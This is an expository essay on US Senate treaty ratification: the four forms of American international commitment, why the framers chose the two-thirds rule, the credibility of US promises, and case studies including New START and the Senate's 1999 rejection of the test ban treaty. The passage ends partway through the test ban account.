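# US Senate ratification politics and the credibility of American treaty commitments

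## The forms an American international commitment can take

Under the US Constitution, a president can make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present approve it. The Senate has rejected some major agreements, including the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and has left others for years without a vote. Presidents make most of the country's international agreements in other ways, with a simple majority in each house of Congress or with no new vote. Some of those agreements have lasted for decades, while others ended soon after a new president took office. A government negotiating with the United States therefore has to work out which kind of commitment it is being offered.

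In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states. American usage is narrower. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide written for Congress, explains that in the United States a treaty is an agreement that the president has ratified after the Senate approved it. An agreement can therefore be a treaty under international law but not in the American sense. For example, the Obama administration joined the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change as an executive agreement, without sending it to the Senate.

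### From negotiation to entry into force

The executive branch negotiates treaties. The constitutional phrase "advice and consent" suggests that senators might have a say before a treaty is concluded, and many scholars think the framers intended this. In August 1789, George Washington went to the Senate chamber to consult on proposed treaties with the Southern Indians. The senators referred the matter to a committee, Washington lost his temper, and he never went back for that purpose. Later presidents have usually brought the Senate a finished text, although the Heritage Foundation's *The Treaty Clause*, an essay by the law professor Michael Ramsey, notes that they often sound out senators informally beforehand.

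Once negotiators agree on a text, an American official signs it. Signature shows an intention to join and creates an interim duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. For most modern treaties, it does not yet commit the country to the terms, and presidents generally tell the other side this.

The president then decides whether to designate the agreement as a treaty and submit it to the Senate. Senators who want a particular agreement submitted have to pressure the president. *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*, an oral history by a lawyer who drafted treaty conditions for senators, describes a committee chairman who threatened to stall diplomatic appointments until the president sent over a specific agreement.

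A submitted treaty goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full Senate or take no action. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not die when a Congress ends. It stays with the Senate until senators dispose of it or send it back, so it can sit in committee through several presidencies without anyone having rejected it.

If the treaty reaches a final vote, senators vote on a "resolution of ratification". The Senate does not itself ratify treaties, as the U.S. Senate's reference page *Treaties* states explicitly, though the resolution's name has probably encouraged the common belief that it does. The resolution gives the Senate's advice and consent, which empowers the president to ratify the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). The president may still decline, so the Senate's action is, in Rynearson's phrase,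 "a necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for ratification.

The Senate can attach conditions to its consent to a treaty. A reservation limits the obligations the United States accepts, an understanding records how it interprets a provision, and a declaration states the Senate's position on a related matter. The president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting these conditions. If the Senate amends the text, the other parties must also agree to the change. In the case of the 1794 Jay Treaty with Britain, for example, the Senate insisted on suspending an article about trade with the British West Indies, and Britain ratified the altered treaty without objection.

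To ratify a treaty, the secretary of state prepares a formal document called an instrument of ratification, which includes most or all of the Senate's resolution, and affixes the Great Seal. For a bilateral treaty, the two governments exchange instruments after each has checked that the other's conditions are consistent with its own. For a multilateral treaty, each government deposits its instrument with a depositary, often the United Nations. The treaty begins to bind its parties when it enters into force, which may happen the same day or much later, since many multilateral treaties take effect only after a set number of countries have ratified them.

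### The four forms

A treaty is one of four forms that an American commitment can take.

| Form | Who must approve it | Binding in international law? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty (US sense) | Two-thirds of the senators present; the president then ratifies | Yes |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Simple majorities of both houses of Congress, before or after the negotiation | Yes |
| Sole executive agreement | The president, on the president's own constitutional authority | Yes |
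| Nonbinding instrument | The executive branch; no vote in Congress | No |

Congressional-executive agreements usually cover trade. Examples include the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Sole executive agreements include the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. The best-known nonbinding instrument of the Cold War is probably the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made commitments on borders, human rights and economic cooperation. No court could enforce the accords, but as Mulligan points out, such texts can still carry moral and political weight.

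The table leaves out executive agreements that rest on authority an earlier treaty gave the president. For example, a defence treaty may provide for bases, and the two governments later settle the details by executive agreement. The United States acquired its naval base at Guantánamo Bay through such an agreement, under a 1903 treaty.

International law does not rank the three binding forms. A sole executive agreement creates an obligation between states just as a treaty does. The forms differ in how many people in the United States had to agree before the commitment took effect, and so in how much political support it had at the start.

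### Why the framers chose two-thirds of the Senate

The two-thirds rule has a precedent in the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, which required nine of the thirteen states to assent to a treaty. CSAC's *The United States, Spain, and the Navigation of the Mississippi River* (2024), from an archive of documents on the Constitution's ratification, describes the main test of that requirement. Spain closed the river to Americans in June 1784, which infuriated the western settlers who depended on it. The next year a Spanish envoy, Diego de Gardoqui, arrived to negotiate a commercial treaty with John Jay, the secretary for foreign affairs. The talks stalled over navigation of the river, and in August 1786 Jay asked Congress to give it up for twenty-five or thirty years in return for the treaty.

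Northern states stood to gain from the trade and had little use for the river. Congress voted seven to five to drop its demand for navigation rights from Jay's instructions, with every northern state present in favor and every southern state against. That was enough to change the instructions, but two votes short of the nine that a treaty required. The southern states held out and the project collapsed, but by then politicians on both sides had begun to talk of splitting the Union. By one report Patrick Henry, perhaps the most influential politician in Virginia, said he would sooner leave the confederation than lose the river.

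The Constitutional Convention met a few months later. An August draft gave the treaty power to the Senate alone. James Madison objected that the Senate represented only the states and proposed giving the president a role. In September a committee divided the power between the president and the Senate, as it remains today. James Wilson of Pennsylvania wanted the House of Representatives to approve treaties too. Roger Sherman of Connecticut answered that treaties needed secrecy, which a whole legislature could not keep, and Wilson's proposal lost by ten states to one. Small states also favoured the Senate because each state has an equal vote there. Wilson also complained that a two-thirds rule would let a minority control the majority. A motion to require a simple majority of all senators instead failed by six states to five.

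The Mississippi's role in the two-thirds rule is a little uncertain. Hugh Williamson, a North Carolina delegate, maintained that the Convention had included two-thirds "for the express purpose" of stopping a majority from giving up the river, but he owned a great deal of western land and was not a neutral witness. The Convention's records do not show how the requirement arose, and the Heritage Foundation essay presents the link to the Articles and the Spanish treaty as a likely inference. That inference is a good one, since the quarrel was recent and bitter. The essay also gives a reason for making treaties harder to pass than laws: Congress can repeal a bad statute, but a bad treaty remains a promise to another country.

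The public defence of the clause focused more on competence than on regions. In March 1788, Jay himself argued in *The Federalist 64* that foreign affairs demand steady attention over years, which a popular assembly whose members changed often could not provide. Senators would serve long enough to learn the business, and staggered elections would always leave experienced members in place. He added that negotiation required secrecy and speed, and that informants would trust a president, but not a large assembly, to protect them.

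Three weeks later, in *Federalist, no. 75*, Hamilton explained why the treaty power should be shared. He described treaties as contracts with foreign nations, distinct from both laws and the execution of laws. He argued that they need the executive's skill in negotiation and, because they operate as law, the involvement of part of the legislature. He thought it unsafe to trust them to a president alone. In his view, a hereditary king has too much at stake to betray his country, but a man of modest fortune who will be a private citizen again in four years might take a foreign power's money. He considered the House too large and changeable to share the power.

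Hamilton was less comfortable with the supermajority. Some critics wanted to require the consent of two-thirds of all senators, including those absent. Hamilton replied that any rule demanding more than a majority tends to hamper government and subject the majority to the minority. He thought two-thirds of those present was the highest requirement that was safe.

### When a treaty also needs a statute

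Once a treaty is ratified and enters into force, it binds the United States under international law, but it does not always determine what American judges and officials must do. The Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but since Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in *Foster v. Neilson* (1829) the courts have distinguished two kinds of treaty provision. A self-executing provision has the force of federal law as soon as the treaty takes effect. A non-self-executing provision generally needs an act of Congress before a court will enforce it, and until then existing domestic law continues to apply.

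The Supreme Court restated in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty commitment is not enforceable domestic law unless Congress has passed a statute to implement it, or the treaty conveys an intention that it be self-executing and the country ratified it on those terms. Judges look at the treaty's wording and the Senate's resolution, because senators sometimes consent on the condition that a provision is not self-executing. Lower courts have held that a treaty cannot by itself appropriate public money, and some have suggested that it cannot by itself create crimes.

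As Mulligan explains, a non-self-executing provision still binds the United States internationally, and the country may be in default if Congress never passes the necessary statute. Whether Congress has a duty to pass it is an old dispute. When the House had to vote money for the Jay Treaty in 1796, Hamilton argued that it had no right to refuse, since the treaty had pledged the nation's faith. Madison, by then a member of the House, replied that a chamber bound to carry out every treaty would have no will of its own. The House did provide the money, but no court has settled the principle, and the House can still hold up a treaty's performance even though the framers gave it no role in making treaties.

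### The credibility problem

Some opponents of the Constitution wanted treaties to be repealable at will, like ordinary laws. Jay replied that "a treaty is only another name for a bargain", and that no nation would accept one that bound it absolutely but bound the United States only as long as Americans liked. Political scientists now call this the problem of credible commitment. A promise is credible when others have reason to expect its maker to keep it, even if the maker would later prefer not to.

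A foreign government dealing with an American president must judge whether the Senate, and perhaps the House, will let the president's signature become a commitment, and whether that commitment will outlast the president who made it. The form of the agreement affects both judgements. An agreement that needs no vote cannot fail in the Senate, but it may start without any support outside the administration.

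The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) provided the standard analysis of the first difficulty. He describes diplomacy as a two-level game in which a leader bargains with foreigners at one table and with legislators, parties and interest groups at another, and a deal has to succeed at both. He calls the set of agreements that could win approval at home a "win-set". A smaller win-set makes it more likely that talks fail, or that a signed deal fails afterwards.

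Putnam then distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a government could deliver but decides it is better off not doing so. In involuntary defection, it fails to deliver because its negotiator could not win approval at home. One of his examples comes from the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s. American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress did not approve the change.

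A partner who trusts a president completely may still hold back for fear of involuntary defection. According to Putnam, German officials hesitated over economic coordination in the mid-1980s because they doubted that the Reagan administration could get a deficit cut through American politics, however sincerely it promised one. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, the other governments likewise worried less about Jimmy Carter cheating than about whether he could deliver what he promised on energy. The risk depends on uncertainty, because negotiators who knew exactly what their legislatures would accept would never bring home a deal that was bound to lose.

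Weakness at home can help a president in a negotiation. A president who can say that the Senate would never accept a clause has a reason to refuse it that the other side can check. But this also gives negotiators a motive to exaggerate the Senate's opposition, and Putnam warns that a government may pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. Outsiders can find the two hard to tell apart.

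Putnam's distinction between voluntary and involuntary defection does not neatly cover a later president who cancels a working agreement. The defection looks voluntary because that president could keep the promise and chooses not to, yet the president who made the promise has not broken it. Much then depends on whether foreign governments attach a reputation to the leader or to the country. Putnam treats how reputations carry over from one to the other as an empirical question and does not try to answer it.

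## Why two-thirds of the Senate is hard to reach

The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present for a president to ratify a treaty. When all 100 vote, that means 67 votes, so 34 senators can block a treaty. If only 97 vote, 65 are enough. Supporters need two votes for every vote against, so it helps the president if a doubtful senator stays away instead of voting no.

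No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so every president needs votes from the other party. The table shows how many, assuming that every senator votes and the president's own party is united.

| Seats held by the president's side | Votes needed from the other side | Share of the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 22 of 55 | 40% |
| 50 | 17 of 50 | 34% |
| 53 | 14 of 47 | 30% |
| 55 | 12 of 45 | 27% |
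| 58 | 9 of 42 | 21% |
| 60 | 7 of 40 | 18% |

A president whose party holds 53 Senate seats needs seven opposition votes to reach the 60 that end debate on an ordinary bill, but 14 to reach the two-thirds required to approve a treaty.

The 34 senators needed to block a treaty could all come from the 17 least populous states, which held about 7% of the fifty states' population in the 2020 census. But those states are politically divided: Vermont and Hawaii elect Democrats, while Wyoming and Idaho elect Republicans. A real blocking group would therefore represent many more people.

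### Where a treaty can stall

Most treaties that fail never reach a final Senate vote. A treaty must first get through the Committee on Foreign Relations, whose chairman, in consultation with the senior member of the other party, ordinarily decides whether to hold hearings and when the committee will vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study prepared for the committee, the chairman also pays close attention to a list of priorities that the State Department supplies at the start of each Congress. No rule requires the chairman to follow the list, or to act at all. The full Senate can take a treaty away from the committee but seldom does.

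A favourable committee vote on a treaty lasts only until the end of the two-year Congress. If the Senate has not finished with the treaty by then, it goes back to the committee, which has to report it again before senators can debate it. The Senate received the Genocide Convention in 1949 and approved it in 1986, after the committee had reported it favourably five times.

The majority leader controls the next step, time on the Senate floor. Opponents cannot filibuster the leader's motion to take up a particular treaty, but they can prolong the debate that follows. Under the full procedure, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, senators first consider amendments to the treaty's text, wait a day, and then take up the resolution of ratification and any proposed conditions. Cloture, which limits further debate to 30 hours, requires fewer votes than approval, so a treaty's supporters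 can always overcome a filibuster if there are 67 of them and they are willing to spend the days it takes.

Senate leaders are often unwilling to spend floor time on treaties. In 2009 Richard Lugar, then the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, complained that leaders of both parties avoided cloture on treaties because it would take too much time from matters with more appeal at home. Kelley and Pevehouse, in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, cite the Law of the Sea Convention as an example. President Clinton submitted it in 1994, and every later president up to the time of their study listed it as a priority. The Senate never voted on it, even though more than two-thirds of senators seem to have supported it at times.

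The Senate copes with its shortage of time by using unanimous consent, which lets it skip most of its procedure if no senator objects. In the closing minutes of the 1998 session, senators approved 30 treaties in a single standing vote. This works well for extradition and tax treaties that no one opposes, but one determined senator can force even a minor treaty to compete for floor time by objecting.

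A treaty that loses the final vote can still be approved later. It returns to the committee unless the Senate sends it back to the president. In June 1978 the Senate voted 49 to 32 for a tax convention with Britain, short of the required two-thirds. Four days later it reconsidered and approved the convention by 82 to 5.

### Conditions as the price of votes

A president who is short of votes can win some by accepting conditions. These conditions go into the resolution of ratification as reservations, understandings or declarations, or as "provisos", which usually concern how the United States will carry out the treaty at home. The Senate adopts each one by simple majority, although the resolution as a whole needs two-thirds. A majority can therefore attach a condition that drives away some of the treaty's supporters, or one that the other country will refuse.

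If a condition changes what the United States has promised, the president is expected to tell the other parties, whatever the Senate calls it. During 1979 hearings on SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union, the lawyer Eugene Rostow said that a reservation had the same effect as "a letter from my mother". The committee responded to such doubts by sorting its conditions into three groups: those it did not need to mention to Moscow, those it would communicate formally, and those that required explicit Soviet agreement. The Senate never voted on SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but it used the same groups for a later missile treaty.

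Changing the treaty's text is much riskier. It amounts to a counter-offer in a two-party treaty and usually to rejection in a treaty with a hundred parties, since nobody will reconvene the conference. Senators who dislike a treaty know this and can propose reasonable-sounding amendments that would defeat it. Senators with honest doubts complain that they see a treaty only once it is too late to improve it. According to the Congressional Research Service, they mostly settle for understandings, which do not change the obligation.

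A president can also offer concessions that never appear in the resolution, promising money, weapons or a change of policy to senators whose votes are in doubt. *The Ratification Premium*, a study of these concessions in arms control, points out that increases in the weapons a treaty does not cover partly offset cuts in those it does. The headline reduction may then overstate how much the country is reducing its military effort.

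### New START, 2010

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) shows what a successful campaign requires. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it on 8 April 2010. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, about 30% below the earlier limit, and revived inspections that had lapsed in December 2009. The military leadership and several Republican former secretaries of state supported it. The Democratic caucus held 58 seats, so Obama needed nine Republican votes if every senator voted.

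The central Republican was Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had led the successful campaign against the test ban treaty in 1999. Kyl said his position would depend on the budget for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. In May the administration promised them an extra $10 billion over ten years. The committee approved the resolution on 16 September. In November the Republicans gained six Senate seats, and two weeks later Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty before the new members arrived.

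According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*, if Obama waited, the treaty would return to a committee with new members, who could ask for new hearings, and then go to a Senate with more Republicans. Administration officials expected a delay of six to twelve months or more. Obama decided to press for a vote in December without Kyl.

Senators voted 66 to 32 to begin the debate, with nine Republicans in favour. Supporters then defeated every proposed change to the treaty's text, any of which would have needed Russian agreement, including John McCain's amendment to delete a preamble paragraph linking offensive weapons to missile defence. The Senate accepted, in modified form, four amendments to the resolution of ratification, which did not need Russian agreement. Two of Kyl's concerned money for the weapons complex and new delivery systems, a third amendment concerned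 missile defence in Europe, and the fourth was an instruction to the president to seek talks with Russia on shorter-range nuclear weapons. On 21 December the Senate voted 67 to 28 for cloture, and the next day it approved the treaty by 71 to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour and 26 against. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes and passed with six to spare.

Obama's promises on weapons spending grew before the Senate approved New START. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward* lists well over $100 billion over a decade for missiles and bombers, and a further commitment of more than $85 billion. These figures overstate the price of the treaty because they cover all planned spending, much of which any administration would have undertaken. The $10 billion promised in May is a better estimate of what the Senate extracted,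 though it is probably too low.

It is also unclear whose votes the money bought. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Kyl secured the $85 billion commitment and then voted against the treaty. McCain also voted no, despite obtaining his amendment on missile defence. But The Hill's *Senate ratifies long-stalled nuclear arms treaty with strong bipartisan support* reports that Obama sent Lamar Alexander and Thad Cochran letters with assurances on modernization, and both senators voted yes. Alexander's announcement the day before the vote brought several colleagues with him. The promises seem to have worked by giving moderate Republicans a reason to break with their leaders, who opposed the treaty to the end.

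*Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) argues that holding the New START vote just after an election gave a few moderates enough cover to break with their party, which may have helped the treaty pass. Even so, New START received far fewer votes than its predecessor, George W. Bush's arms treaty with Russia, which had no provision for verification. The Senate approved that treaty 95 to 0 in 2003. John Kerry, who led the floor campaign for New START, told reporters that "70 votes is yesterday's 95."

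### Chemical weapons and disability rights

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production and possession of chemical arms, helps show how the concessions needed to win two-thirds of the Senate have changed. It reached the Foreign Relations Committee in 1993. The committee sent it to the full Senate in 1996, but senators debated it without a final vote, and it went back to committee when that Congress ended. More hearings followed, bringing the total to 14 days. In April 1997 the Senate removed the convention from the committee and approved it by 74 to 26, with 28 conditions attached. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it.

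The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities looked much easier. Its Republican supporters included Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader, who came to the chamber in a wheelchair for the vote in December 2012. The vote was 61 to 38, five short of the 66 needed with 99 senators voting. In *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*, Taylor (2019), a former lawyer for the committee, attributes the defeat mainly to an outside campaign led by a homeschooling association. The campaigners argued that the convention would let the government interfere with parents who teach their children at home. Taylor flatly rejects that claim, but several Republicans who had signalled their support still changed their minds at the last minute.

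Supporters tried again in the next Congress. They held two hearings with thirteen witnesses and drafted a resolution with three reservations, eight understandings and two declarations, each meant to answer an objection. The homeschooling argument faded, but opponents produced others, and the treaty never returned to the floor. Such conditions can satisfy a senator worried about a treaty's effects, but they are little help when the senator's concern is that voting for it will hurt in the next primary.

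Republican votes in favour fell from 29 for the chemical weapons treaty to 13 for New START and 8 for the disability convention. Three such different treaties cannot establish a trend by themselves. The disability convention did worst even though it probably required the least of the United States. Human rights treaties have long had particular trouble in the Senate, but subject matter does not explain why senators who had favoured the convention abandoned it within days.

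### The record

By 1999 the Senate had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*. The disability convention brought the number of rejections to 22. The Senate has therefore approved almost 99% of the treaties it has either approved or rejected, which makes the two-thirds requirement look easy to meet.

More recent counts are less encouraging. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service for the 1990s and from Taylor for later years.

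| Congress | Treaties approved |
|---|---|
| 1993–1994 | 27 |
| 1995–1996 | 37 |
| 1997–1998 | 52 |
| 1999–2000 | 52 |
| 2013–2014 | 4 |
| 2015–2016 | 7 |
| 2017–2018 | 7 |

Of the 18 treaties in the last three rows, 17 passed unanimously without floor time. They dealt with subjects such as extradition, fisheries and maritime boundaries, and committee staff deliberately avoided drawing outside groups' attention to them. The exception was Montenegro's admission to NATO, which passed 97 to 2. From 2021 to 2024 the Senate approved about five more treaties, including the admission of Finland and Sweden to NATO, an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on refrigerant gases, and a tax convention with Chile that had been pending since 2012. The newest entry on the Senate committee's list of treaties, an agreement with the United Arab Emirates on legal assistance, dates from January 2025.

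The small number of rejections is misleading because Senate leaders rarely call a vote they expect to lose. A public defeat embarrasses American negotiators and annoys other governments, so a treaty without enough support usually stays in committee. The Senate occasionally returns old treaties in batches, and these returns do not count as rejections. A volume of Senate precedents from the Government Publishing Office records such returns in 1937, 1947 and 1952, with some of the treaties dating from as early as 1910. The Senate sent back 17 more in October 2000.

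Presidents also hold treaties back from the Senate. In 1995, Foreign Relations Committee chairman Jesse Helms and 26 other senators sponsored a resolution urging Clinton not to submit the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. They were seven short of the 34 needed to block a treaty if all senators vote. As a senator, Obama pressed Bush to submit a tobacco control treaty that the United States had signed in 2004, but six years into his own presidency he had not submitted it either. *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making* (Peake, Krutz and Hughes, 2012) found that in his first three years Obama made executive agreements at about the usual rate but used treaties far less often than earlier presidents.

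Treaties can remain pending for reasons other than Senate opposition, so counting them all as defeats would overstate that opposition. Some have become obsolete, and others have no opponents but also no senator willing to spend time on them. A new president may not want a predecessor's treaty, which would make a vote pointless.

### What the quantitative studies find

The most consistent pattern political scientists have found across many treaties is ideological. Auerswald and Maltzman (2003) found that conservative senators were more likely to attach reservations, and DeLaet and Scott (2006) found that they were more likely to oppose arms control treaties between 1960 and 2001. Krutz and Peake (2009) showed that either a third of the senators or the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee can hold up a treaty, depending on how far their views are from the president's.

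Krutz and Peake also found that treaties took longer when the president's party was stronger in Congress, which they could not readily explain. Kelley and Pevehouse tried to explain it by studying 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed. Presidents had sent 320 of them to the Senate, after an average wait of 1.8 years, and the Senate took another two years on average to approve a treaty. The longest waits were 43 years for a president to submit a treaty and 41 years for the Senate to approve one. About a quarter of the treaties never completed the process.

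In a year when the president's party had a majority, a waiting treaty had about a 16% chance of going to the Senate, compared with 20% otherwise. The difference is modest, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if strong presidents ratified more treaties. One explanation is that treaties compete with domestic laws for time and political effort. A president whose party controls Congress has a rare chance to pass laws that voters will notice, and treaties, which few voters follow, can wait.

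Senate delays fit the same logic. Treaties moved about 40% more slowly outside presidential election years, when senators can more realistically hope to pass laws, and a treaty that needed a separate implementing statute also took about 40% longer. A markedly more conservative committee chairman added nearly as much time. Human rights treaties waited more than 15 years longer than environmental ones. The percentages are a safer guide than the six-year delays Kelley and Pevehouse derive from some of them, because they calculate those delays for a human rights treaty, the slowest kind.

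Their statistical models stop in 2008 and leave out bilateral treaties, many of which the Senate approves in bundles, so they offer little evidence about the more partisan Senate that followed. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* uses estimates of each senator's ideology and historical evidence to argue that polarization and the demands of elections explain more of the opposition to New START than ideology alone does. It also finds that such opposition was not unique to that treaty. *Brakeman or booster?* compares 24 American decisions on arms control treaties from 1963 to 2021 and reaches the compatible conclusion that strong groups of conservative sceptics in the Senate, combined with other factors, helped bring about the decline of arms control after the Cold War.

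Polarization makes it harder to find the last few votes from the opposition party. It also slows each treaty's passage, because opponents have more reason to use every delay the rules allow, and a majority leader may then abandon a treaty that has enough votes to pass.

### Other countries' rules and the case for this one

*Treaties' End* (Hathaway 2008) compared every national constitution in force in 2007 and found only five countries besides the United States that generally require a supermajority to approve a treaty: Algeria, Burundi, Iraq, Micronesia and the Philippines. In 124 countries the voting threshold is the same for treaties as for ordinary laws. The practical difference between the United States and other countries may be larger than these figures suggest. In a parliamentary system the government normally has a majority already, so a majority requirement seldom stops it from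 approving a treaty.

Hathaway concludes that the United States should make nearly all its agreements by majority vote of both houses. In her view, the regional bargain behind the two-thirds rule is no longer needed.

Defenders of the rule reply that treaties should be hard to approve because they are hard to take back. According to the Heritage Foundation essay, the framers had a particular reason to think so, because a weak republic could not risk giving stronger powers a grievance. A modern version of this argument matters more for credibility. A treaty that wins 67 votes nearly always has supporters in both parties, so a new president is less likely to bring in people who opposed it from the start. Easier approval would let through commitments that half the country rejected, and foreign governments would have good reason to doubt them.

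The vote on New START gives this argument some support, since the treaty's backers had to answer Republican worries about missile defence and ageing weapons before they could win. But the rule also blocks commitments that have broad support. The disability convention had 61 votes, from both parties, and the Law of the Sea Convention apparently had enough to pass for some of the years it spent waiting. A minority that cared more than the majority did, or a shortage of time, stopped them. The rule also cannot filter agreements that presidents never submit, and the harder approval becomes, the more reason presidents have to choose another form of agreement.

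## How the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999

On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Clinton had signed three years earlier, with 48 senators in favor and 51 opposed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, this was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles. Sixty-two senators had asked their leaders to put off the vote, but it went ahead.

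### What the treaty bans

A state that joins the treaty promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and must not help or encourage anyone else to conduct one. The ban covers explosions of any size and has no end date. Earlier agreements were narrower. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and a 1974 US-Soviet treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Negotiators began work on the full ban in Geneva in January 1994, and Clinton was the first leader to sign it, on 24 September 1996. The United States had not tested a weapon since 1992.

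The treaty bans nuclear explosions but does not restrict the weapons themselves. Its members may take warheads apart, rebuild them, replace their components and design new ones.

In *A Closer Look*, a law review comment on the Senate's decision, Kuchta (2001) describes a monitoring network of 337 facilities and an international centre that screens their data. The stations measure seismic waves, sound waves in the ocean and very low-frequency sound in the air, and they sample the atmosphere for radioactive material. A member that suspects a test can ask for an on-site inspection, which goes ahead if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote for it.

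The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it, so each of them has a veto. These states had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the text. Any of them might have been able to build at least a crude bomb, and a ban that left some of them free to test would have been worth much less to the others. Senator Herb Kohl told the Senate on the day of the vote that 41 of the 44 had signed and 26 had ratified. India and Pakistan, which had both tested weapons in May 1998, had not signed, and Russia and China had not ratified. American ratification alone could not have brought the treaty into force, but supporters expected it to put pressure on the other states that had not ratified.

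### Two years in committee

Clinton sent the test ban treaty to the Senate on 22 September 1997. In January 1998 Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote that he would hold no hearings on it until Clinton submitted two unrelated sets of agreements, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and a group of protocols to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Helms disliked the ABM Treaty because it restricted American missile defences. The Russian parliament had not yet ratified START II, a nuclear arms reduction treaty, and the administration was holding back the ABM protocols until it did. Clinton therefore could not easily meet Helms's condition, and the test ban treaty stalled.

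The delay also made the treaty's supporters complacent, writes Daryl Kimball, who directed a coalition of groups campaigning for it, in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*. Few people on either side prepared for a vote, he writes, because they did not expect one. The administration gave priority to enlarging NATO, and Clinton appointed someone to run the campaign for enlargement but no one to run a campaign for the test ban. Clinton's impeachment, the war over Kosovo and accusations of spying at the nuclear weapons laboratories then took up much of the first half of 1999.

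Helms denied that he had neglected the treaty. He gave the Senate a list of 14 hearings at which witnesses or senators had discussed it (Congressional Record, *Remarks by Senators on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1999). All 14 hearings were on other subjects, including India's nuclear tests, policy towards China, the foreign affairs budget and Iraq.

In the spring of 1999 Senator Jon Kyl and a few colleagues began asking Republican senators how they would vote on the treaty, avoiding anyone who might reveal the effort. They prepared briefing books and arranged meetings with weapons scientists and former officials, including James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense. Kyl later said that by 14 September he had the 34 votes needed to block the treaty. By the end of the month he had 42 of the 55 Republican senators.

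Democrats were campaigning in public and did not know about this count. On 20 July all 45 of them signed a letter calling for hearings. A June poll had found that 82% of Americans and 80% of Republicans favoured the treaty, and the Democrats hoped this would persuade Republican senators. Helms replied by suggesting that Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, the treaty's most persistent advocate, write to the president asking for the ABM and Kyoto agreements. In September Dorgan threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until its leaders scheduled the treaty.

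On 22 September the Democratic leaders met Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser. They agreed to propose a nonbinding resolution calling for hearings and for a vote by 31 March 2000. They considered whether Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, might respond by scheduling a vote immediately, and decided this was unlikely.

### The agreement of 1 October

A week later Lott proposed ten hours of debate and a vote by 7 October. When the Democrats objected, Helms said he was astonished that senators who had demanded a vote for so long would now refuse one. Dorgan was willing to go ahead even without a hearing. On 1 October Lott offered somewhat more time and Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, accepted, although he called the procedure unfair and even dangerous.

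The Democrats had several reasons to accept terms they disliked. They had demanded a vote so publicly that refusing one would have looked foolish. If the Senate did not act before the election year, it would probably not return to the treaty until 2001, and the Democrats thought further inaction might do as much harm abroad as a defeat. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, asked whether it was better to die "with no one knowing who shot you" or with the world knowing who did it. Some Democrats also thought a defeat would give them a good issue for the 2000 election.

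Supporters also misread the Senate. In *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*, Kimball (1999) reports that they believed 20 to 25 senators were undecided and that they needed about 15 of them. Some White House staff thought two weeks was far too short to win over Republicans and urged Democratic leaders to refuse the deal, but the White House did not stop it.

The deal was a unanimous consent agreement, which any senator could have blocked. Under its terms, printed in the Congressional Record for 1 October 1999, the Senate would take the treaty from the Foreign Relations Committee on 6 October and begin debate on 8 October. Senators would have 14 hours to debate the treaty, plus four hours for each of two amendments, one from each party's leader. They could offer no other amendments, reservations, conditions, declarations or understandings, and the final vote would follow immediately.

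The parties argued for the next two weeks about whether this was a fair hearing. On the day of the vote, Daschle compared the number of days the Foreign Relations Committee had spent on earlier treaties, while Helms compared the hours of floor debate. The table combines both sets of figures, which come from the Congressional Record for 13 October.

| Treaty | Committee hearings (days) | Floor debate (hours) |
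|---|---|---|
| Conventional Forces in Europe, 1991 | 5 | 6 |
| START I, 1992 | 19 | 9½ |
| START II, 1996 | 8 | 6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 14 | 18 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | 1 | 22 (scheduled) |

Helms was right that the test ban had plenty of floor time by recent standards. Daschle's comparison matters more, because senators normally learn about a treaty and negotiate over it in committee. The Armed Services Committee held three days of hearings that week, but they mostly concerned the treaty's effect on American weapons.

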